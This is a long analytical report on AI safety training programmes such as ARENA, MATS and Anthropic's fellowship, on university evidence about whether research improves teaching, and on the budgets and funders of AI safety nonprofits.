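ARENA is short for Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. In its second run, in May and June 2023, ARENA spent six weeks on neural network basics, transformers and mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning, training at scale, and a final project. Apart from the project, Redwood had taught or planned to teach all of this in its MLAB bootcamps, whose material ARENA reused. The syllabuses don't show how many exercises ARENA copied, but the resemblance has lasted. In June 2026 participants still worked in pairs and spent a day building GPT-2 from scratch. They also studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence about Bob and Alice, about three years after Redwood gave up that kind of research.

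ARENA's biggest structural change since 2023 has been to replace training at scale with a week on evaluations, meaning tests of what language models can and will do. Its summer 2026 course also had a good deal of new material. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and now works at Google DeepMind, wrote a chapter on alignment science. David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, added newer reinforcement learning methods, and James Hindmarch, who leads the programme, added exercises on AI control. ARENA doesn't say who wrote its new interpretability exercises.

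Redwood dropped interpretability research and moved on to AI control. ARENA teaches both subjects, and it could learn about them from published papers, as any competent course could. But adding topics seems to be easier than removing them. Interpretability still has a full week, to which ARENA has added more techniques, and some participants reported getting through only about half of the material. One asked whether the subject deserved so much emphasis now that the industry's priorities were changing. ARENA says it is considering how to improve the week.

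### ARENA's latest results

ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course. It reported offering 30 places in one part of its report and 35 in another. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. All 26 answered surveys before the course and on its last day, a higher response rate than almost any other programme can report.

Their average confidence out of ten rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. The gains were similar in the ARENA course of January and February 2026, which had 29 participants and less of the new material. This similarity is a weak argument against updating the course, because people can become as confident in an obsolete technique as in a current one.

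Participants thought that learning the summer's material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. Reinforcement learning accounted for 3.3 of the 9.6 weeks and evaluations for 1.3. One participant wrote that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. A well-run course can provide these even if its organizers do no research.

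Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them because they were at ARENA or the London office that hosts it. In the winter group, four were in hiring processes, one of them because of ARENA. In total, 3 of the 55 participants could trace a possible job to the course by its last day. Later surveys would probably find more such cases, since most of the others were applying for jobs or planning to.

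### How MATS chooses mentors, and mentors choose participants

MATS began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. It brings newcomers to Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks to do research under a mentor, who usually works for an AI company, a university or a nonprofit. MATS gives participants money, housing, office space and computing power, but does not pay the mentors.

The fullest account of how this works is *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. MATS's leaders chose the mentors first. They considered how much each person's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and how the mentor would otherwise have spent the time. They also wanted a mixture of approaches in case some failed. Each mentor then set questions and tasks for applicants and decided whom to take. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, but individual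 mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

This is closer to the discipline view's ideal than anything the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) or FAR.AI has described. A bad choice hurts the mentors themselves, because they will spend the next few months with that person. In a survey, 95% of mentors said taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects.

MATS's staff still make one important judgement about research when they choose which mentors to admit. Interpretability was the subject of 52% of that winter's final presentations, and MATS later decided that this was too much. It planned to reduce the share and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. CAIS faced the same problem when it decided how much each research topic was worth, but MATS had to solve it without researchers on its staff.

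| Cohort | Applicants | Participants | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2025 | not published | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | about 2,200 | 120 | 100 |

The retrospective's summary gives 20 mentors, though the retrospective later lists 23. The summer 2025 figures come from MATS (2025), and the participant and mentor figures for summer 2026 are planned numbers from MATS's *Summer 2026*. Another cohort finished on 4 December, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, but MATS does not seem to have published the cohort's size yet.

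The number of participants per mentor at MATS has fallen from about three to just over one. By contrast, Redwood's small staff had to direct dozens of beginners during REMIX. An organization that relies on outside researchers as mentors can recruit more of them as it grows, although each may only have an hour or two a week to give. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each scholar.

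#### Research managers

MATS employs research managers to compensate for mentors' limited time. It first tried the current system in autumn 2023 with scholars mentored by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. A manager met each scholar weekly to discuss their progress, any obstacles, any need for more computing power and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a short report. Perez found these reports almost as useful as his own one-on-one check-ins.

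The following winter, 92% of the 56 scholars who answered the final survey had met a research manager at least once. The median scholar estimated that this had helped them get 10% more done and valued it at $1,000, while the median mentor valued it at $3,000. These are guesses about a free service, but they suggest that a good part of supervising beginners is noticing when someone is stuck, which takes some familiarity with research but perhaps not a research career.

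#### How well selection works

The summer 2026 cohort drew 2,200 applicants, so mentors could no longer read every application. Language models graded the early stages, and about 600 people went on to apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, examined whether applications predicted how mentors later rated participants. It is not on MATS's website, so it warrants some caution. A commercial programming test predicted admission quite well, but in three cohorts its scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. All the application data combined explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

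This is partly because mentors only rated people who had been admitted. If nearly all of them are good programmers, programming ability can't explain much of the difference in their ratings. Still, CAIS found something similar in ML Safety Scholars, where nothing in the application predicted grades. Researchers may be better than administrators at judging beginners, but neither programme has good evidence that anyone can judge them well from an application form.

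### How Neel Nanda's teaching changed

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind selects participants through a more demanding process. In November 2023 he accepted 30 people for about five weeks of remote training. For the first three weeks they watched him do research, attended lectures and read papers together. They then worked in pairs on a two-week research project, and he chose 10 of them for the main programme, mostly based on the quality of that project.

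The training course in mechanistic interpretability covered the field's core techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's internal activity into separate, understandable features. The reading groups discussed the Bob and Alice paper and three others that explain networks in similar detail. Participants also discussed whether mechanistic interpretability is useful, so they heard some doubts early on.

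By the summer of 2025, the projects had broadened. One group of Nanda's scholars studied the reasoning that models write out before answering, partly with methods that don't examine the model's internals. Another tried to stop models from detecting that they were being tested. A third still used sparse autoencoders, but to analyse data sets and find patterns in models' output.

For the summer of 2026, Nanda described his approach as "pragmatic". Participants would start from a safety problem that researchers can make progress on with today's models, then use whatever tool suited it, such as studying a model's internals, or reading its written reasoning and changing parts of it to see what happens. In 2023, newcomers had instead learned a set of techniques first and then looked for behaviour to explain with them.

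Here the second of the five signs, a researcher's changed views altering what newcomers learn, appears in a programme with no research team. MATS's descriptions show the change but not which results led to it, so they are weaker evidence than a dated experiment followed by a revised lesson would be. But the change went further than Redwood's revisions to its training. When Redwood's researchers lost faith in their method, Redwood had already committed a curriculum, software and dozens of invited guests to it. A MATS mentor writes a new description for each cohort and can change the subject without persuading an employer to redesign a course.

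Arthur Conmy, who worked on the Bob and Alice paper and REMIX, now mentors at MATS. His projects compare interpretability techniques with simpler methods on safety problems, a comparison missing from much of the early interpretability work.

Relying on outside mentors also keeps rival approaches available. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, offered to mentor agent foundations research in the summer of 2026, so newcomers could still learn a subject that MIRI had dropped. A mentor could also teach a failing approach for years if MATS kept inviting them. The arrangement also depends on who has time to mentor. Many of that summer's empirical projects came from a session where Anthropic invited dozens of researchers from its own staff, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere to pitch ideas, so a few large employers have considerable influence over what participants study.

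### What MATS participants do afterwards

MATS now says that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It counts more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. In the spring of 2026, MATS said that 10% of its 527 alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. In 2025, it listed Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, among the start-ups its alumni had co-founded.

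The 75% figure comes without a response rate or a definition of working in the field. A smaller but clearer follow-up by MATS covered 36 scholars who stayed on for several months in 2024. Three quarters had published something, counting forum posts and code as well as papers, and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. These scholars had been selected twice, first for the programme and then for the extension, which accepted 72% of applicants.

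*Where do MATS alumni go?* covers a survey of 123 respondents from the third quarter of 2025. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer. The unsigned analysis of the survey concludes that people credited skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true if the other three answers are combined. People who liked MATS and did well afterwards were probably more likely to reply.

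Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* relies less on MATS's own surveys. It uses 647 public profiles of people who had been through nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Roughly 80% still worked in AI safety, and the share for MATS was about average. Clay called this only a rough indication, because the judgements were quick and the profiles covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field may also have removed the fellowship from their profiles.

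About 15% of the MATS alumni in Clay's data had already done another fellowship. Seven people had moved directly between MATS and ARENA, so both programmes can count them as successes.

### Next to programmes with research teams

The closest current comparison is probably Anthropic's fellowship, in which the company's own researchers supervise newcomers for four months. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

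| Programme | Own research team | People counted | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, all cohorts before 2026 | No | not stated | 75% work in the field |
| MATS extension, 2024 | No | 36 | 75% published in some form; 61% in full-time safety work |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | No | 26 | 6 had jobs, all arranged before the course |
| Anthropic Fellows | Yes | over 200 | over 65% published; over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic |
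| Redwood's first MLAB | Yes | 28 | Redwood hired 3 |
| CAIS's ML Safety Scholars | Yes | 63 | no published record of careers |

Nothing in the table suggests that MATS does worse for having no research team, but the figures are not a sound basis for ranking the programmes. CAIS mostly taught undergraduates online, while 28% of the MATS scholars in winter 2023–24 had a PhD or were studying for one. Anthropic can hire its own fellows, whereas MATS cannot hire many of its scholars. The publications counted may be conference papers or forum posts, and some programmes asked participants about jobs on the last day while others asked months or years later.

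ARENA and MLAB are better matched, since they taught similar material to similar people. But the main result Redwood reported from MLAB was how many people Redwood hired, and ARENA can't be compared on that measure because it has no research jobs to offer. The comparison does show that an organization with an in-house research team can offer good students jobs.

#### Is MATS a research organization after all?

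MATS reports more than 215 publications, well above the 109 papers that CAIS had counted from its computing cluster by the end of 2024. MATS also reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of its publications have at least 59 citations each. Someone who believes in-house research matters could therefore argue that MATS succeeds because it is a research organization, so its success does not test the discipline view.

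MATS's participants do research, but their mentors' employers have usually shaped the questions. MATS's list of projects from summer 2025 also overlaps with Anthropic's list of work by its own fellows. Both include Petri, a tool for quickly finding signs of misalignment in AI models. By the definition used for the other organizations, MATS hosts its participants' research, and its staff mainly choose mentors, manage projects and run the programme.

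Even so, the objection is half right. MATS is evidence that people who do research should choose and supervise newcomers, but it is also evidence against the claim that the organization running the training needs to employ them. In its present form, MATS also depends on other organizations employing researchers, so its success is no reason for Redwood or Anthropic to close their research teams and only train people.

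### The missing control group

These figures leave out what the participants would have done otherwise. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked whether 17 programmes, including ARENA, MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, had published any comparison of their participants with rejected applicants or a similar group. None had, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

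In an early survey MATS ran of its alumni, to which 46% replied, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and 10% thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months. The 78% is hard to interpret because it includes "possibly" answers, which could apply to almost any publication.

Other answers suggest that many participants were already heading into alignment research. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, 24% of scholars expected that without MATS they would have been doing alignment research on their own, and another 13% expected that they would have been doing it with a mentor. In a separate survey, 35% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that MATS's results may partly reflect its skill at choosing motivated people.

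Some individual cases are stronger. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, where he now mentors. One new organization could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, which an average would not show.

A programme's effect on the field depends on whether its graduates would have found their jobs anyway, and also on who would have filled those jobs otherwise. If a laboratory hires a MATS graduate in place of an equally good candidate, the field has not grown, however much the graduate benefited. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this. One way to get some would be to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

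#### A study of near misses

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. Programmes already have applicants' scores, and the two groups should be similar. A researcher would count how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Researchers have studied grants and start-up programmes this way, but no such study of an AI safety training programme seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

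Small cohorts are the main difficulty. If 30 of 40 people just above the line were working on AI safety, compared with 24 of 40 just below it, the difference would be 15 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 35, so the programme might have had no effect. With 200 people on each side and the same percentages, the interval would be about 6 to 24. Most programmes would have to pool their data to reach that number of people.

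Comparing accepted and rejected applicants is harder at MATS, because mentors rank their own applicants and no single cutoff separates the two groups. The roughly 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, excluding any who later got a place, would still make a reasonable comparison group.

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, argued that a near-miss study would leave out the people who matter most. ML4Good expects its best three participants to achieve more than the other twelve combined, and those three are never near the cut-off. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to those who barely got in. Either view could be right, but a near-miss study would only measure the effect on applicants near the cut-off.

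Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, was more worried about another commenter's suggestion of admitting some applicants at random. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and would not accept people they hadn't chosen, and that AI may match human abilities within a few years. These are fair reasons not to hold a lottery, but they don't apply to checking what past applicants are doing now. That would require nothing from mentors, although programmes would need a lawful basis for using the old applications. ML4Good has said it will aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

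## Whether research improves teaching in universities

Universities have far more teachers and students than any AI safety programme, and researchers have been comparing those teachers for decades. Many academics hold a view much like the discipline view, believing that research and teaching naturally support each other. HEQCO's *The Nexus of Teaching and Research* (2020) links this belief to the tradition of Wilhelm von Humboldt, who founded the University of Berlin.

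### The near-zero correlation

The best-known test of this belief is a meta-analysis by Hattie and Marsh, *The relationship between research and teaching* (1996), which they later described in *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (2004). It combined 498 correlations between the quality of academics' teaching and research from 58 earlier studies. Early studies of this relationship mostly measured teaching by students' or colleagues' ratings, and research by publications, citations or colleagues' ratings.

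The weighted average correlation between research quality and teaching quality was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, about 52% of above-average researchers are also above-average teachers, compared with 50% if the two are unrelated. The type of university, the subject and the choice of measure made no difference. One academic called the result "total twaddle and rubbish", and many others did not believe it either.

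A correlation near zero could still hide a real benefit. Marsh had earlier suggested that good researchers might have more ability as teachers but less time to teach, so that the two effects cancelled out. Hattie and Marsh tested this on 182 academics at one university. Those who spent more time on research tended to spend less on teaching (a correlation of −0.33). But research ability was not significantly related to teaching ability, even by the academics' own ratings. The relation was no stronger among academics who believed that their research helped their teaching.

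Some people have used these findings to argue that governments should fund research and teaching separately. Hattie and Marsh reject that conclusion, because many people are excellent at both even when the correlation is zero. They also compared individuals and departments, not whole universities. A lecturer who publishes nothing can ask a colleague who does research what is new in the field, so comparing the two can't show what students would lose if the university employed no researchers.

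### Judging teachers by what students do next

Student ratings are a poor measure of teaching because they partly reflect a teacher's popularity and generosity in marking. Figlio and Schapiro (2017), in *Are great teachers poor scholars?*, measured it by students' later results instead. They followed 15,662 students who entered Northwestern University between 2001 and 2008, and studied 170 tenured academics who had each taught at least 20 of them in the students' first term.

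One measure of teaching was whether a teacher's students did better than expected in later courses on the same subject, and the other was how many students switched to the subject after taking the class. The two were almost unrelated, so the teachers who attracted the most students to a subject were no better or worse at teaching it. This suggests that an AI safety course that persuades people may not train them well, though programmes often hope that one course will do both.

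Figlio and Schapiro measured research by whether teachers had received university honours for outstanding scholarship and by how their h-index compared with that of colleagues in the same department. Neither was related to either measure of teaching. Teachers at the 75th percentile for improving students' later results were only about one percentage point less likely to have received a research honour than those at the 25th.

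Figlio and Schapiro call these results "precise zeroes", which slightly overstates their precision. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about −15 to 12 percentage points for that one-point difference. This rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one. Everyone in the sample had done enough research to get tenure at a leading university, so the study compares good researchers with better ones.

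Figlio, Schapiro and Soter found in *Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?* that first-term students at Northwestern learned relatively more from teachers outside the tenure system than from tenured and tenure-track academics. The difference came entirely from the worst teachers. About a fifth of the tenured and tenure-track academics taught extremely badly, while few of the others did, presumably because the university did not renew the contracts of bad teachers. An AI safety organization can get the same advantage by replacing those who teach badly, whether or not they do research.

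### Introductory and advanced courses

Students usually choose their courses, and good students may choose well-known researchers, so their results may not show how well those researchers teach. The business and economics school at Maastricht University in the Netherlands avoids this problem by assigning students to tutorial groups at random. Each group has at most 16 students, everyone on a course takes the same exam, and the tutors share the marking.

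Palali, van Elk and colleagues (2017), in *Are good researchers also good teachers?*, compared the exam grades of students whose tutors had different publication records. Neither having published in the previous four years nor the number of publications made a clear difference. But master's students whose tutor had published in a top journal scored 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a respectable effect, given that tutors had no control over the syllabus.

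The table gives the effect for each level of student, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Students | Effect of a tutor with a top-journal paper | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First-year bachelor's | 0.15 | −0.8 to 1.1 |
| Second- and third-year bachelor's | 0.02 | −0.9 to 1.0 |
| Master's | 0.38 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

Palali and colleagues concluded that research quality helps master's students because their courses are more specialized and closer to their teachers' interests. This explanation is plausible, but the confidence intervals for bachelor's students are so wide that the true effect could be the same for them. The master's result is also not very secure, since it fell to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the tutor's academic rank. Rank and publications are correlated, so their effects are hard to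 separate. Rank alone does not seem to matter much. Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz also studied randomly assigned tutorial groups in *Are Professors Worth It?* and found that rank was unrelated to students' performance.

Master's students did not rate the tutors with top-journal papers significantly higher, and second- and third-year bachelor's students rated them about a point lower. A training programme that relied on satisfaction surveys might therefore miss a benefit of having researchers teach, or even conclude that researchers were worse teachers.

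Other evidence on whether the level of the course matters is mixed. Palali and colleagues describe a study at Erasmus University Rotterdam in which qualified researchers got worse student evaluations in the first two years but better ones in the third year and in master's courses. At Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students at random, professors with a higher h-index tended to be less effective teachers. Figlio and Schapiro found no relationship between research and teaching in either introductory or more advanced classes, though they had fewer advanced classes to study.

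### Newer evidence from two million syllabuses

At Maastricht, senior staff gave the lectures and usually set the exam, so the study could not test whether researchers choose better material. Biasi and Ma (2025) studied the choice of material in *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success* by comparing the text of about two million American course syllabuses with 20 million academic articles. A syllabus scored higher if it resembled recent articles more than older ones. A 2020 computing course that taught Julia, a fairly new programming language, would score higher than one that taught Visual Basic.

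Courses differed a lot, even within one university, and most of the differences came from the instructors. Scores rose sharply when a new instructor took over. Instructors with more publications, citations and grants taught more recent material, especially in graduate courses. So did instructors whose research matched the course. This is the best university evidence for the claim that researchers keep a syllabus current.

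Biasi and Ma also linked syllabuses to student records at seven public universities in Texas. When students chose a course, they could see the previous term's syllabus but not the updated one, so any changes were close to random from their point of view. An increase of one standard deviation in the average score of a student's courses raised the chance of graduating by 4% and of going on to graduate school by 11%. Earnings were about 7% higher four to six years after graduation. But among students in the bottom fifth for entrance test scores, graduation rates fell slightly.

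Biasi and Ma removed lasting differences between instructors from the student analysis to isolate the effect of the material, so these results do not show that students did better because their teachers were researchers. An instructor who reads widely but publishes nothing could presumably give students the same benefit.

It is also unclear who benefits most. The 2025 draft found the largest gains in graduate school attendance among students from poorer families. A newer version, Biasi and Ma (2026), in *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, reports larger gains for students with better preparation and more family resources.

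### A worker with two tasks

Universities may get little benefit from combining research and teaching because of how they reward their staff. Hattie and Marsh looked at a large New Zealand university which, by law, had to show that its research and teaching were closely linked. The university gave separate awards for research and teaching but none for combining them. Only one of its promotion rules mentioned applying research to teaching.

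Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what can go wrong when an employer rewards only one of two tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure.

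In a simplified version of the model, an employee works 40 hours a week and enjoys research and teaching equally. Her employer can count her papers but can't tell how well she teaches. The employer needs both, so the value of her week is her hours of research multiplied by her hours of teaching.

| Arrangement | Hours of research | Hours of teaching | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary and a request to divide her time equally | 20 | 20 | 400 |
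| Bonus for papers | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for papers that also leads her to work longer | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for papers and ten compulsory hours of teaching | 30 | 10 | 300 |

On a fixed salary she has no reason to refuse the equal split. With a bonus for papers, each hour of teaching costs her money, so she stops teaching. Even if the bonus makes her work harder, the extra effort is worth nothing to the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. Compulsory teaching hours help, but 300 is optimistic because she still has no financial reason to prepare her classes well.

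The problem is smaller if teaching helps her research. Suppose each of her first ten hours of teaching improves her papers more than another hour of research would, perhaps because students find mistakes in her work. She will then teach for ten hours without any rule or extra pay. If instead research only makes her a better teacher, as the discipline view holds, her students learn more from each hour, but she still loses money by teaching.

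The model only partly fits universities. Promotion at Maastricht, for example, depends largely on publications, which gives researchers there a reason to neglect their teaching. But in Hattie and Marsh's meta-analysis, the correlation between time spent on research and time spent on teaching was only −0.17, and academics who spent more time on teaching were not better teachers. Either the extra time did little good, or the ratings were too crude to show the improvement.

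### What carries over to AI safety

Some parts of both research and field-building in AI safety are easy to count, such as papers or participants, and others are not. If managers reward the counts, they should expect many minor papers and large, undemanding courses, and splitting the organization in two would not prevent either.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on designing jobs is more useful here. If two employees put in different amounts of effort, the employer should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other those that are hard to measure. The first can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything important. In a training programme, an operations manager could have targets for enrolment and costs, while a researcher on a fixed salary chose the syllabus and judged applicants. MATS divides work between its staff and mentors in roughly this way. However, in this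 part of their model Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that doing one task teaches people nothing useful for another, so it can't be used to decide whether the person who chooses the syllabus should also do research.

Biasi and Ma found that active researchers teach newer material. This should matter more in AI safety, where courses go out of date faster than in most university subjects. But a syllabus scores well on their measure if it uses the language of recent papers, whether or not those papers are right. Redwood's REMIX programme would have scored very well for teaching causal scrubbing, a method that few people outside Redwood adopted.

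University lecturers seldom work with their first-year students again, whereas researchers who train newcomers in AI safety often hire them or write papers with them. A mentor at MATS who teaches a participant badly will have a less useful collaborator for the rest of the project. In terms of the model, teaching helps the mentor's research, so the mentor has a reason to teach well even though nobody measures it. The closest university equivalent is a professor supervising a doctoral student, which none of these studies measured. The studies' results apply better to the Center for AI Safety's large online courses, whose graduates will mostly never work with its researchers.

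The university studies can't test whether research helps an organization choose applicants or decide which programmes to keep. Lecturers rarely choose who takes their courses, and random assignment removes any choice.

An AI safety programme could copy the Maastricht method by randomly assigning participants to groups led by researchers or by specialist teachers, then having outsiders mark their work without knowing who taught each participant. It would need about 400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on Maastricht's master's students, and more if people in the same group influence one another. The Center for AI Safety's online course on AI safety, ethics and society, which 240 people joined in 2024, could reach that number in two years. But the course is introductory, and according to the discipline view, the benefit is smallest at that level.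 ARENA is more advanced but takes only about 30 people at a time, so it would need more than a dozen cohorts.

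## Who pays for the combination, and how the money is divided

The shared-budget view holds that research and outreach share little more than a budget and a reputation. An organization's accounts should reveal how much of the budget they share, because accounts can show who pays for each activity and how easily the organization could move money from one to the other, though not whether a researcher improved a course.

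American charities report their finances to the tax authority every year on Form 990, which is public. A charity has to describe its three largest programmes and give the cost of each, but it decides how to divide its work into programmes. The form has no separate lines for research and outreach.

### Income, spending and staff

| Organization | Year | Income | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
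| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | 2022 | $6.7 million | $0.8 million | 5 |
| CAIS Action Fund | 2024 | $3.6 million | $2.4 million | not stated |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | $24.3 million | $8.6 million | 22 |
| Redwood | 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.9 million | 38 in 2022 |
| Constellation | 2023 | $6.0 million | $2.8 million | 13 |
| MIRI | 2025 | $4.6 million | $7.7 million | 28 in 2024 |

One year's income is a poor guide to an organization's size, because a charity may record a multi-year grant all at once. Redwood took in only $22,060 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, but had $6.5 million at the end of the year, enough for about two more years at its 2024 rate of spending. The figures for CAIS come from its first year, and it has grown much larger since. Lucidodata's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists CAIS as a similar organization with revenue of $10.2 million,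 and puts Constellation's 2024 revenue at $12.6 million.

MIRI reports the clearest split between research and outreach. Its *Financial Statements* show that it spent $3.25 million on research and $1.76 million on outreach in 2024. In 2025, research spending fell to $1.76 million and outreach spending rose to $3.80 million. The audited total for 2025 is $7.66 million, higher than the earlier figure of about $7.1 million. Advertising spending rose from $250 to about $350,000 in the year MIRI's book came out, and book sales and royalties brought in $378,000.

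Even this split depends on judgement. MIRI divides salaries by estimating how its staff spent their time. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, gives three examples of research, all of them papers on AI governance. Someone who sees those papers as part of the campaign for a treaty would say that MIRI now does very little independent research. The notes to the 2025 accounts still describe its work as studying the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", although the team that did most of this left in June 2024.

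FAR.AI spent $2.96 million on research, $1.96 million on events, $1.46 million on grants to outside researchers and $1.14 million on its Berkeley office, according to Siviq's copy of its 2024 return. The last three are field-building and made up 61% of programme spending, a large share for an organization that describes itself as a research nonprofit. The true share may be higher, because the research figure includes mentoring and practical support for outsiders.

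The return also suggests that by the end of 2024, FAR.AI had paid out about an eighth of the $12 million it received for grants. This assumes that all of that year's grants came from that award. FAR.AI recorded the year's grants as one payment to an organization in Europe, perhaps ETH Zurich, the only European institution among its four listed grants.

The other organizations' spending is harder to divide. Intellispect's summary of Redwood's return for 2022 lists Constellation, AI research and the MLAB bootcamp as programmes. It breaks costs down by type, such as $2.07 million for premises, rather than by programme, so it doesn't show what the bootcamps cost. The descriptions can also be careless, as when Redwood wrote that it had "prepared for" MLAB in a year when it ran the bootcamp twice.

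CAIS's return for the same year, also on Intellispect, lists a workshop, a competition and the philosophy fellowship as key activities, but none of the technical research by its own staff. CAIS described the fellowship as both research and field-building, which is fair because the philosophers wrote papers and also recruited other philosophers. Even with perfect bookkeeping, the fellowship could not be classified as only one or the other.

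CAIS's lobbying is easier to separate because a different legal entity, the Action Fund, does it. Donors can therefore support CAIS's research without funding the lobbying, or the reverse, though the two organizations share a name and Hendrycks is involved in both. Siviq puts the Action Fund's spending at $2.4 million in 2024, up from about $139,000 the year before.

### How funders award the money

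Accountants distinguish between money that a charity can spend as it likes and money that comes with a donor's conditions. The conditions may specify a purpose or only a period of time, so they are an imperfect sign of how far a donor has divided the budget. Still, the organizations differ widely in how much of their money carries conditions.

| Organization | End of year | Net assets | Share with donor conditions |
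|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | 2022 | $10.9 million | 0% |
| CAIS | 2022 | $5.8 million | nearly 100% |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | $22.5 million | 66% |
| MIRI | 2025 | $12.4 million | 2% |

At the end of 2022, Redwood's leaders could move any of their reserves between researchers, office space and bootcamps, while FAR.AI's leaders had much less freedom to do so.

The main funder of these organizations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has awarded both general support and grants for specific purposes. It gave Redwood four early general-support grants totaling $9.42 million, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant page. In June 2023 it made a separate $3 million grant for the Constellation office, which people from about 20 organizations were using (Open Philanthropy's *Constellation*). Constellation was still a Redwood project at the time. FAR.AI has received separate awards for events,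 its office, its grants and its research.

Other funders have been less specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023) records $500,000 for general support and describes both the research and Constellation. According to Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, FAR.AI received $14.4 million in 2025 from the National Philanthropic Trust, which passes on money from other donors, for the stated purpose of "public, societal benefit". This doesn't show who chose FAR.AI or which of its programmes they wanted to support.

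A grant for one activity doesn't necessarily increase how much an organization spends on it. Suppose a nonprofit has $2 million of its own and plans to spend half on research and half on outreach. A donor who cares only about research gives it another $1 million for research. The nonprofit can use the gift for the research it had already planned and spend all of its own $2 million on outreach, so research spending stays at $1 million.

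This trick stops working when the grant is much larger than the existing budget. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to FAR.AI, mostly for expanding its research team, comes to about $9.6 million a year. That is more than three times what FAR.AI spent on research in 2024, so FAR.AI would have to do far more research to keep to the grant's terms.

Several grants to an organization may also reflect the judgement of a single funder. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024, of which $9.2 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation that has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. A funder that is too optimistic about an organization can repeat that mistake in each grant.

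AI companies contribute much less. OpenAI's nonprofit gave CAIS $333,333 in 2024, less than 3% of the total. CAIS later campaigned against OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but the gift is probably too small to explain the campaign. FAR.AI promises in *We are committed to transparency* to take no more than 10% of its revenue from for-profit AI developers. This limit is looser than it sounds, because a large grant raises it. In 2024 it would have allowed about $2.4 million, most of what FAR.AI spent on research, though FAR.AI's earned income from all sources that year was only $429,000.

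MIRI hardly depended on new grants when it changed direction, so its leaders could move money from research to outreach without first persuading a funder. It had received major gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). As it spent its savings, its net assets fell from $19.7 million at the end of 2023 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025.

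### Redwood and its main funder

In March 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood counted just over $21 million in grants to the organization. Open Philanthropy had given $20 million of this and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $1.27 million. About $14 million was for Redwood's own operations and $7 million for Constellation. The critics probably missed some grants, because ProPublica shows contributions of $25.9 million for 2021 and 2022.

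The critics thought these sums were too large for such a young organization. Open Philanthropy made its first grants when Redwood had little to show except its founders' reputations. The critics suspected that conflicts of interest were partly responsible. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was on Redwood's board, and some of Redwood's leaders and directors had personal relationships with Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff also worked from Constellation's office, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. It disclosed its staff's use of the office when it announced the 2023 grant.

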